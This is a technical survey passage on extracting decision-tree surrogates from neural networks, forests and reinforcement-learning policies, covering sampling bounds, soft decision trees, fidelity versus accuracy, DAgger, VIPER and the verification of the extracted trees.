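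Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many samples are needed to choose a split reliably. At each node, their algorithm compares the best split with the alternatives and estimates the probability that a fresh sample would favour a different one. If the probability is too high, it generates more inputs. The number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between two splits, so halving the difference requires about four times as many inputs.

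Zhou and colleagues tested this on a random forest, a large group of trees that predict together, trained on artificial data with five features. They built 100 trees from the same forest at each of three limits on how many inputs the algorithm could sample per node. All 100 had the same structure only when the limit was a million. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases at every limit, so measuring fidelity did not reveal that the structure was unstable. This instability is one objection to treating the tests in a tree as the teacher's reasons.

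*Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022) gives a much smaller number of queries for a narrower question. If the feature is already chosen and has one best threshold, n uniformly random inputs locate that threshold to within about ±3(b − a)/2n with 95% confidence, where a and b are the ends of the feature's range. For ages from 20 to 80, 1,000 inputs locate it to within about a month. Together, the two results suggest that most of the queries are needed to choose between features that are almost equally good.

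Small errors near the root still matter because they change which inputs reach every node below. Lu and Lee therefore repeat the sampling, typically 100 times at each node, and keep the most frequent split. This takes a lot of computing, so they do it only for the few splits that people will read, and grow the rest of the tree in the ordinary way.

### What readers could do with the trees

Bastani and colleagues also tested their trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about two surrogates of a model that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. One was a tree with 31 nodes, and the other was a much shorter rule list, in which each rule applies only if none of the rules above it did.

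The students answered at least as accurately with the tree as with the rule list, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). One question about the rule list required noticing that only its first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication. 65% of the students answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. A tree shows which tests apply to a patient, while a reader of a rule list has to keep track of every rule that did not apply. The difference was not significant in a second comparison, between a tree and a set of independent rules for a controller that balances a pole on a cart.

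These questions were about the surrogates, so Bastani and colleagues separately checked whether the correct answers also held for the diabetes model. Of the four questions they could check, the tree's answers held for all four and the rule list's for three. The participants were unusually well prepared, and doctors might find a 31-node tree harder to understand than they did.

### The diabetes model and the missing doctor visits

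The diabetes model was a random forest, not a neural network, and it predicted poorly. Bastani and colleagues trained it on diagnoses, prescriptions and demographic details from a healthcare provider with 578 patients, 11.8% of whom had diabetes. Its F1 score against the true labels was 0.24. If the test patients had diabetes at the same rate, labelling everyone high-risk would score about 0.21.

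The tree nevertheless exposed a strange pattern in patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It checked whether they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and classified those who did as low-risk and the rest as high-risk. A physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients with one of these diagnoses had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes.

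The data fitted this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor visits had a significantly higher risk of diabetes than those with one. The pattern also appeared in the forest's predictions and in a second provider's records. If a clinic used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it could withdraw care from patients whose risk is low because they are receiving it.

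A ranking of features by their overall influence would not have revealed this pattern, which holds only within one group. None of the diagnoses were among the forest's 40 most influential features. Abdominal pain, for instance, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk across all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. The tree helped generate a hypothesis, which the researchers then had to check against the records.

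Trees have also revealed faults that researchers introduced on purpose. In *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and included the time until it returned as an input. This feature appeared in all ten of the seven-node trees they extracted, and was at the root of six.

They also compared ten neural networks trained to identify the origin of wines. Five had F1 scores of at least 0.955, and the other five scored 0.741 or less. A test on "chlorides" near the top of the extracted tree almost perfectly identified the bad networks, and no tree from a good network had one. This gives a developer a place to start investigating, but it does not prove that chlorides caused the failures.

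### When invented inputs are unlike real ones

A network's training constrains its outputs only near the training data, and elsewhere they can be close to arbitrary. Suppose that in a bank's records, people with high incomes always pay high taxes. An algorithm that draws the two features independently will generate many people with high incomes and almost no taxes. The network will still classify them, and the tree may use several of its few tests to faithfully reproduce those classifications, even though the tests are irrelevant to every real applicant.

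More queries do not correct this, as Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *GEAR*. Their teachers are tabular foundation models, large networks that predict new rows of a table from the labelled rows they receive as input. The students, which are smaller and faster, first learn from the teacher's outputs on invented rows. In the mathematical bound on a student's error, the cost of using invented rows is

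B × TV(P, Q) + 2C/√M,

where M is the number of invented rows, B and C are constants, and TV(P, Q) measures how far the distribution of invented rows is from that of real ones. Quadrupling M halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

Their experiments measured how much this can affect AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With TabPFN as the teacher, on two-class tasks, students made of many trees scored 2.6 to 2.7 points lower when trained only on invented rows than with ordinary training on real data. After further training on real rows, they scored 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than with ordinary training. Using only real rows with the teacher's predictions gave a gain of 0.9 to 1.1 points, so the invented rows added less than half a point. With a different teacher, TabICL, the students improved even when trained only on invented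 rows. These students are too large to read, and AUC here measures accuracy, not fidelity, but the mismatch between real and invented inputs would affect a single tree too.

One remedy is to generate inputs close to real data. Zhou and colleagues take a real example, add a little random noise to its continuous features, and occasionally change a category. Deeper in the tree, they start only from real examples that reached the node. However, a deep node may have only a handful of these, so the generated inputs are all variations on a few cases. Lu and Lee instead assume uniform sampling in their theorems, which covers rare cases well but does not reflect where real inputs lie.

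Measuring fidelity involves the same choice. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of copying tree-based models through queries, reports fidelity both on inputs spread evenly over the whole input space and on ordinary test data. Its method recovers random forests exactly, so it scores 100% on both, but an inexact surrogate can score differently on the two.

### Querying in 2025 and 2026

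TREPAN still appears among the predecessors of newer extraction methods such as *CORTEX* (2025). But some recent work fits trees to a teacher's outputs without generating new inputs. For one baseline, *MotherTree* (2026) samples a class for each training row from TabPFN's predicted probabilities, adds the relabelled rows to the original data and trains a CART tree.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 methods, including CART trees fitted to a forest's predictions, on 67 datasets and 11 simulations. No method was best on every criterion, and the methods that matched the forest's predictions most closely did not always use the same features as the forest.

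*Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) trains copies on up to a million synthetic inputs, each labeled with its class and its distance from the teacher's decision boundary. Including the distance helped most when the number of inputs was small or moderate. It often made the copies more accurate but less faithful to the teacher.

The largest change is that a language model can now decide which queries to make. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted a flaw in 24 of 32 models that predicted how stroke patients would fare. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only a model's predictions. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own code to query each model, typically in about 12 calls, and then wrote a surrogate as a long sum of terms.

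These surrogates matched the models with an average R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for surrogates that an analyst fitted by a standard method. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate, with an average of 0.941. Access to the weights raised R² only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951, for the two networks without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra also found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, though a script written for the purpose found all 24.

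The surrogates were much less readable than TREPAN's trees. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of which multiplied two features. GPT-6 Astra also described the models' problems in words, but 60% of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model.

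## Soft decision trees trained on the network's probabilities

TREPAN learns only from the class that a network ranks first. Most classifiers output a probability for every class, and the lower-ranked probabilities contain information about what the network has learned that the top label doesn't. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability of "carrot".

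### What the other probabilities add

A network computes a score z for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose a network gives one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. These probabilities show which digit each 2 resembles, but they are too small to affect training. At a temperature of 4, the first image's probability of being a 3 rises to about 3% of its probability of being a 2, and its probability of being a 7 rises to about 0.6%, which is enough for a smaller model to learn from. Probabilities used as training targets are called soft targets, and ordinary labels are called hard targets.

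Hinton and colleagues tested how much soft targets can convey by removing every 3 from the images used to train a small network. The small network learned only from a large network's probabilities for images of the other nine digits, yet it classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. After the researchers raised its bias for the class "3" to the value that worked best on the test set, it got 98.6% of them right.

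*A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that small networks reached higher accuracy with soft targets than with hard ones, and that the advantage grew with the number of digits to tell apart. But *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that a very accurate and confident teacher produces soft targets that look like hard ones, which removes the benefit.

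Soft targets should be especially useful for trees because the lower nodes receive little data. A soft target gives a probability for each of the ten digits, so each image provides more information than it would with only a label.

### How a soft tree works

Frosst and Hinton train their tree by gradient descent, the method used for neural networks, which repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work with yes-or-no tests, because a slight change to a threshold leaves most inputs on the same side and the error unchanged. Their tests therefore give a probability. At node i, an input x goes right with probability

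pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and left with probability 1 − pᵢ(x). The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The vector wᵢ holds one weight for each input feature. For images it has one weight per pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture, and Frosst and Hinton call it a filter. The bias bᵢ shifts the point at which both branches are equally likely.

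The inverse temperature β controls how decisive the test is. If x·wᵢ + bᵢ is 0.5, the input goes right with a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 10. (This temperature belongs to the tree's tests and is separate from the one in the teacher's softmax.)

The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it. If an input goes right at the root with probability 0.9 and right again with probability 0.8, it reaches that leaf with probability 0.72. Each leaf ℓ has a probability distribution over the classes, Q^ℓ, which the tree learns during training. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots" because, after training, each leaf's distribution is the same for every input.

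### The loss and the balance penalty

The paper describes its loss in words as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target distribution, weighted by the leaf's path probability. The printed formula is

L(x) = −log( Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Q^ℓₖ ),

where P^ℓ(x) is the path probability and Tₖ is the target probability of class k. This cannot be right as it stands. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the outer logarithm is applied to a negative number, for which it has no real value. Without the outer logarithm, the formula matches the description:

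L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Q^ℓₖ.

Suppose the target for an image is 70% "3" and 30% "8". One leaf has a path probability of 0.9 and predicts 80% "3" and 20% "8". The other has a path probability of 0.1 and predicts 10% "3" and 90% "8". Their cross-entropies with the target are 0.64 and 1.64, so the loss is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1.64 = 0.74. Training can reduce the loss by changing the leaves' distributions or by raising the first leaf's path probability.

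Unlike the greedy algorithms in the previous section, this method fixes the size of the tree in advance and adjusts all the tests together. It can get stuck when a node sends almost every input the same way. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so gradient descent barely changes the test, and one side of the tree goes unused. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton add a penalty for unbalanced splits. They first compute αᵢ, the average probability of going right at node i, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The penalty at that node is

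−λ(0.5 log αᵢ + 0.5 log(1 − αᵢ)),

where λ sets its strength. It is smallest for an even split, at 0.69λ, and rises to 1.20λ if 90% of the probability goes one way and 2.31λ if 99% does.

An even split is less desirable lower in the tree, where a node may have to separate two classes of very different sizes. Frosst and Hinton got better accuracy by halving the penalty with each level of depth. Deep nodes also receive few examples from each training batch, which makes αᵢ unreliable, so Frosst and Hinton averaged it over more batches for deeper nodes.

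### One leaf or all of them

A trained soft tree can output either the distribution at the leaf with the highest path probability or the average of all the leaves' distributions, weighted by path probability. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate. In the example above, the averaged distribution has a cross-entropy of 0.61 with the target, lower than that of either leaf.

Averaging over all the leaves makes the explanation much longer. In a tree of depth 8, the average over all 256 leaves involves all 255 filters, whereas the path to one leaf involves eight. Frosst and Hinton therefore use the single most probable leaf for their results.

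Taking the more probable branch at each node does not always lead to the most probable leaf, although Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues describe the tree as taking the right branch whenever its probability exceeds 0.5. Suppose an input goes right at the root with probability 0.6, and the two leaves on that side split this probability almost evenly. The more probable of the two then has a path probability of about 0.33. If one leaf on the left receives 95% of that side's probability, its path probability is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so it determines the prediction even though the input was more likely to go right.

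The most probable leaf can also have less than half of the total probability. If each of the eight tests on a path gives 90% probability to the branch leading to that leaf, the leaf's probability is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

### Accuracy, and the range of possible agreement

Frosst and Hinton tried the method on three datasets: MNIST (images of handwritten digits), Connect4 (positions from the board game, labelled with the game's final outcome) and Letter (numerical measurements of printed capital letters). The trees had depth 8 for MNIST and Connect4, and depth 9 for Letter.

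| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation raised accuracy by two to three percentage points each time. This closed about half the gap between the label-trained tree and the teacher on MNIST, but only about a sixth on Letter, where the teacher was a group of networks. The paper gives one figure per model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

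These figures measure accuracy, and the paper does not report fidelity. However, two models' accuracies on the same test set limit how often they can agree. Let a be the teacher's accuracy and s the tree's. Both models are right on at least a + s − 1 of the inputs, and they agree on all of those. They disagree on at least |a − s| of the inputs because, as noted earlier, their accuracies cannot differ by more than their rate of disagreement. Therefore

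a + s − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a − s|.

On MNIST, the distilled tree agrees with its teacher on between 95.97% and 97.55% of the images. For the tree trained on labels, the range is 93.66% to 95.24%. These ranges don't overlap, so distillation must have increased fidelity as well as accuracy.

On Letter, the distilled tree agrees with its teacher on between 76.9% and 85.1% of letters, and the label-trained tree on between 73.9% and 82.1%. These ranges overlap, so the accuracies are not enough to determine whether distillation improved fidelity. Even at 85.1% agreement, the distilled tree gives a different answer from its teacher for about one letter in seven.

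The MNIST targets also combined the network's predictions with the true labels, and the true labels train the tree to depart from the network's mistakes. This method is better suited to replacing the network with the tree, as Frosst and Hinton propose, than to explaining the network.

### Whether people can read a path of filters

Some filters have a clear meaning. In a tree of depth 4 that Frosst and Hinton trained on MNIST, one node near the bottom only has to distinguish 3s from 8s. Its filter responds to ink in the two places where added strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The root filter of the Connect4 tree separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre.

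But the MNIST tree they show has only 15 filters, while the one that reached 96.76% accuracy has 255. A path through the larger tree has eight filters with 784 weights each, or 6,272 numbers in total. That is too many to read, so a reader has to interpret the filters as eight pictures, and a filter that separates several digits from several others may have no simple description. The pictures also don't show which pixels mattered for a particular image, since this depends on the pixels' brightness as well as their weights.

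Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) argues that soft trees are easier to interpret than networks because every test uses the original image rather than the output of earlier layers, and because a penalty can reduce the number of paths to study. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2019) argues that listing a path explains little when the input is an image, since a single class can have many paths. It proposes highlighting the pixels on the path instead.

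Filters can be hard to read even with few inputs. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) compares two trees for balancing a pole on a cart, a task with four inputs. The hard tree's root tests whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.800, while the soft tree's root computes σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99), where s₀ to s₃ are the four inputs.

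In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) measured how many features each test relies on. Let ρⱼ be feature j's share of the total absolute weight at a node. The effective number of features is 1/Σⱼρⱼ², which is 1 if a single feature has all the weight and m if m features share it equally. On a set of digit images with 64 pixels, the average test used about 45. A penalty that favours concentrated weights cut this to 9 and raised accuracy from 92.3% to 94.6%. Two standard penalties on the size of the weights gave higher accuracy, 94.9% and 96.0%, but left 30 and 43 effective features.

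On a dataset of wines with 13 features, Yang's penalty cut the effective number from 8.9 to 1.5, while accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%, or about two more errors on a test set of 36 wines. Yang trained these trees on true labels and did not test them on people. A path of six tests with nine pixels each is much shorter than one with 45, but it still involves up to 54 pixels. (Another approach, covered in a later section, is to build the tree on features that an image network computes internally.)

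### Soft and hard splits

The simplest way to convert a trained soft tree into a hard one is to replace each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test that uses the same weights and bias, and each leaf's distribution with its most probable class. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, measured the loss from this conversion on 10,000 artificial points with two features and four classes. Their temperature is the inverse of β, so lowering it brings each sigmoid closer to a yes-or-no test.

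| Temperature during training | Accuracy of soft tree | Accuracy after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

When training started with soft tests and gradually hardened them, the converted tree performed almost as well as the soft one. Training with nearly hard tests from the start gave a worse tree, because gradient descent works poorly on them. Moayyedi and Yang write that the soft tree, with 63 tests, offers little or no interpretability. The converted tree sends each input down a single path, but before pruning it also has 63 tests, and each still uses a weighted sum.

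*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also replaces the weighted sum at each node with the single feature that has the largest weight, and rescales the threshold to match. This makes the tree much easier to read but can make it perform much worse. When Marton and colleagues converted soft trees for the pole-balancing task in this way, the average reward fell from 500, the maximum, to 128.

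Another option is to train a hard tree directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) rounds the sigmoid's output to a yes or no when making predictions, but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. The tree then needs no conversion after training, though *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) reports that training with such mismatched gradients substantially impairs the trees.

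Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared the fidelity of soft and hard splits in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. Each of their surrogates is local, meaning that it imitates a network with four hidden layers only on altered copies of one input. They fitted an ordinary tree to the network's outputs on these copies, replaced its hard splits with soft ones, and adjusted all the splits and leaves by gradient descent. The table gives the average R² between surrogate and network, with a linear surrogate for comparison.

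| Dataset | Linear | Hard tree | Soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The soft tree matched the network better than the hard tree did on all eight datasets, though the linear surrogate matched it best on Ames house prices. The soft trees also received extra training, so softness alone does not explain the gain. In an example on the wine data, smoothing the splits without further training made the tree's decision regions worse.

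The soft trees' explanations were less consistent on six of the eight datasets when the researchers repeated the process with new random copies of the same input. The largest drop was on digits, where average similarity between explanations fell from 0.961 to 0.816. These explanations were lists of feature weights, so the comparison doesn't test whether people can follow a path through a soft tree. It also doesn't show that one soft tree would match a network better than one hard tree across a whole dataset, where a single set of splits has to fit every region.

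## Decision trees that imitate a control policy

A policy chooses an action at every step. The situation at that step is called the state, a run from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. Policy networks are usually trained with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward.

Policies are harder to imitate than classifiers because each action affects the next state. Misclassifying one loan application doesn't change the next application, but if a tree steers a car slightly too far left, the car ends up closer to the edge of the road. A good driver is rarely that close to the edge, so a tree trained on the driver's own runs has few examples of how to get back.

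### How errors grow over an episode

Suppose a tree agrees with its teacher on 99% of states, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If disagreements were independent, the tree would have about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of matching its teacher for the whole episode.

How much a disagreement matters depends on what happens next. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let T be the number of steps. Let εₜ be the probability that the tree and the teacher disagree at step t of the teacher's own episodes, and ε the average of εₜ over all steps. Until the first disagreement, the tree's episode is identical to one of the teacher's, so the first disagreement comes at step t with a probability of at most εₜ. After that, the tree may reach states its training data never covered. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step t and every later step, which is T − t + 1 steps. Therefore

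extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the tree can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can ruin. If every mistake ruins the rest of the episode, a tree with 99.9% agreement loses an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step episode and 19 in a 200-step episode. With 99% agreement, it loses an average of about 114 steps out of 200.

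*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on the tree's extra cost grows with the square of the episode length T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems. But if the teacher could always recover from a wrong action at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the rate at which the tree disagrees with the teacher on the states that the tree itself visits. This suggests training the tree on those states.

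### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method for doing so called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Run the teacher, record the states and its actions, and train a surrogate on them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would take there, and add them to the dataset.
4. Train a new surrogate on the whole dataset, and repeat from step 2.
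5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that performs best in validation.

DAgger was first tested on linear controllers, not trees. One controller imitated a person playing the racing game Super Tux Kart on a track from which the kart could fall. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., controllers trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

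If the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl), DAgger is guaranteed, after enough rounds, to produce at least one surrogate whose error on the states it visits is close to the lowest that any single surrogate of its type could achieve on all the states collected. The loss for a decision tree does not have this shape, so the proof does not cover trees, though DAgger is still a reasonable procedure for them.

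### VIPER

Basic DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows why this can be a mistake. In its example, a corridor has a large reward down a side exit near the left end and a very slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left differs from the teacher in only one step, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs at every step except the last, yet earns almost as much as the teacher.

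Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward if the policy takes action a in state s and the teacher acts from then on. Let V(s) be the expected future reward if the teacher acts from the start. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the loss from taking the worst available action there. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and the worst move would lower the expected score by only 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move costs a full point, so that state gets ten times the weight.

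Each round of VIPER follows DAgger until the training step. VIPER then samples the collected states with probabilities proportional to their weights and fits an ordinary CART tree to the sample. Many teachers trained by reinforcement learning already compute Q. If a teacher outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

Bastani and colleagues compared the two methods on Atari Pong, where the return runs from −21 to 21. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that achieved each return.

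| Return | DAgger | VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 nodes | 31 nodes |
| 20 | 3,459 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 21 | 7,967 nodes | 769 nodes |

The tree and its teacher both scored 21. The teacher played from images, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers. The tree can therefore show a strategy that works as well as the teacher's, but not how the teacher extracts information from the screen.

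The tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves, whereas the trees in Piltaver and colleagues' study of comprehensibility had at most 11 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees are explainable, because one can always list the tests behind an action, but that people cannot work through the deep ones themselves. Harder tasks can require even larger trees. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

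### What the trees made it possible to prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because computers can check them. In their simplified Pong, the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and, like its teacher, achieved the maximum return. But an automatic solver found a failure in under five seconds. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

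The researchers fixed this in two ways, by adding a test at the root that triggers a safer action and by making the paddle slightly longer. After each fix, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided the ball has a minimum vertical speed. The original network did not fail in the case the solver had found, so the translation introduced this flaw. The network may have had other flaws, but the researchers could not check for them. A proof about a tree applies to the network only if the two agree on every state relevant to the proof.

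On cart-pole, where a cart must move right while balancing a pole, a tree with a single test achieved the maximum return. The solver proved that this tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, assuming a linear approximation of the physics.

The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the target position, in a version where the cart does not have to travel. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. So they extracted another tree from a classical controller instead and proved that it was stable in a small region around the target.

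For each of five states, it took under three seconds to measure how far the inputs could change before the Atari Pong tree changed its action. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds to do the same for a Pong network on four of those states, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These figures are from 2018, and both the tools and the networks have changed since.

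### Surrogates for policies that play Atari games

Qian and Zhao (2026) chose training states differently in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which builds on SILVER, an earlier method for tasks with two actions. They studied the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, with 9 actions, and Road Runner, with 18. Their teachers came from the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, DQN and A2C.

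Part of the network compresses each screen into 16 numbers, which serve as the surrogate's input features. The method calculates each feature's Shapley value, a measure of how much the feature contributed to the policy's output in a given state. It groups the states by these values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it selects a state about equally far from both centers, which supposedly lies near the boundary between two of the policy's actions. The original SILVER inferred the action for each selected state from the clusters, while Qian and Zhao query the policy. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled states.

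The nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man form only 36 pairs, so each surrogate for that game learns from 36 states, chosen because they are unusual. How often a surrogate matched its teacher's action was not always a good guide to its return. A logistic regression matched the PPO teacher's action in 82.9% of Ms. Pac-Man states but had a low return. A tree for Road Runner matched the DQN teacher's action in only 54.7% of states but had a higher return than the teacher.

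*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and trains surrogates on every state in the teacher's episodes. It uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of its teacher's and adds results for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game.

| Game and teacher | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
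| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table omits the A2C teachers for the two Atari games because each took the same action in every state, so a tree with one leaf matched them perfectly.

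In LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN teacher on 78.0% of states, and the logistic regression agreed with it on 73.0%. But the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return and about twice the teacher's, so it would be a better replacement for the teacher than an explanation of it. The A2C and DQN teachers performed worse than the PPO teacher, and dividing by a low return makes differences look larger.

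Linear regression did badly partly because it treats the numerical action labels as quantities. In LunarLander, 1 means firing the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a linear surrogate whose output falls midway between left and right fires the main engine. Qian and colleagues also attribute the poor results to errors that accumulate until the spacecraft crashes. ReShap omits DAgger's step of running the surrogate and labelling the states it reaches, so its training does not correct such errors.

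The trees that achieved these returns are larger than the ones in the paper's diagrams, which stop at depth three. The LunarLander diagrams are easy to interpret because their tests concern quantities such as vertical speed and rotation. In one example, the tree fires the main engine when the spacecraft is falling quickly and not rotating much. The Atari trees test features with no known meaning, such as "feature 13".

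### The Ms. Pac-Man studies with people

In both papers, participants received a decision tree and the feature values for four Ms. Pac-Man states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues had 50 participants.

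Participants could answer the questions by comparing numbers, without understanding the game, what the features represent or why an action makes sense. In one of the four questions, feature 2 is 6,187.522, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 12 is 6,892.513. All three values are below the thresholds on the path to action 7 in Qian and Zhao's tree. The correct answer was the tree's action, not the teacher network's, so high accuracy would not show that participants could predict the network either.

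Another problem with the larger study is that its 50 participants probably saw the tree from the earlier paper, not ReShap's. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the earlier tree. The path that Qian and colleagues show through ReShap's tree tests features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less. If the participants did see the earlier tree, their accuracy, speed and trust are not evidence about ReShap.

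### When the teacher's actions are continuous

A network that outputs a force can produce any value in a range, while an ordinary regression tree can output only one value per leaf. This limit on the tree's outputs is called quantization. If the network's forces vary from 0.2 to 0.6 among the states at one leaf, the tree must assign them all the same force, such as 0.4. More training data does not remove this error.

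Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, studied this problem on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They trained a decision tree to imitate a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, whose output was a force between −3 and 3. They limited the tree to depth 7, so it could output at most 128 different forces, one per leaf.

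To make such a small tree work, they gave it an extra feature, called pole urgency:

urgency = θ + K·ω,

where θ is the pole's angle, ω is its angular velocity and K is a constant. A pole that leans right but is already swinging back needs less correction than one that is still falling. An axis-aligned split on angle or velocity alone cannot express this, but a single test on urgency can. They also added random noise to the teacher's actions while collecting data, which pushed the pole into near-failures and provided examples of how the teacher recovers. This serves a similar purpose to DAgger, although the states still come from the teacher's runs.

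The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect return. But the network held the pole nearly still with smooth forces, while the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force and the pole swung between two angles. The return did not reflect this difference because the reward was one point for every step the pole stayed up. On a real machine, the constant switching could cause severe wear.

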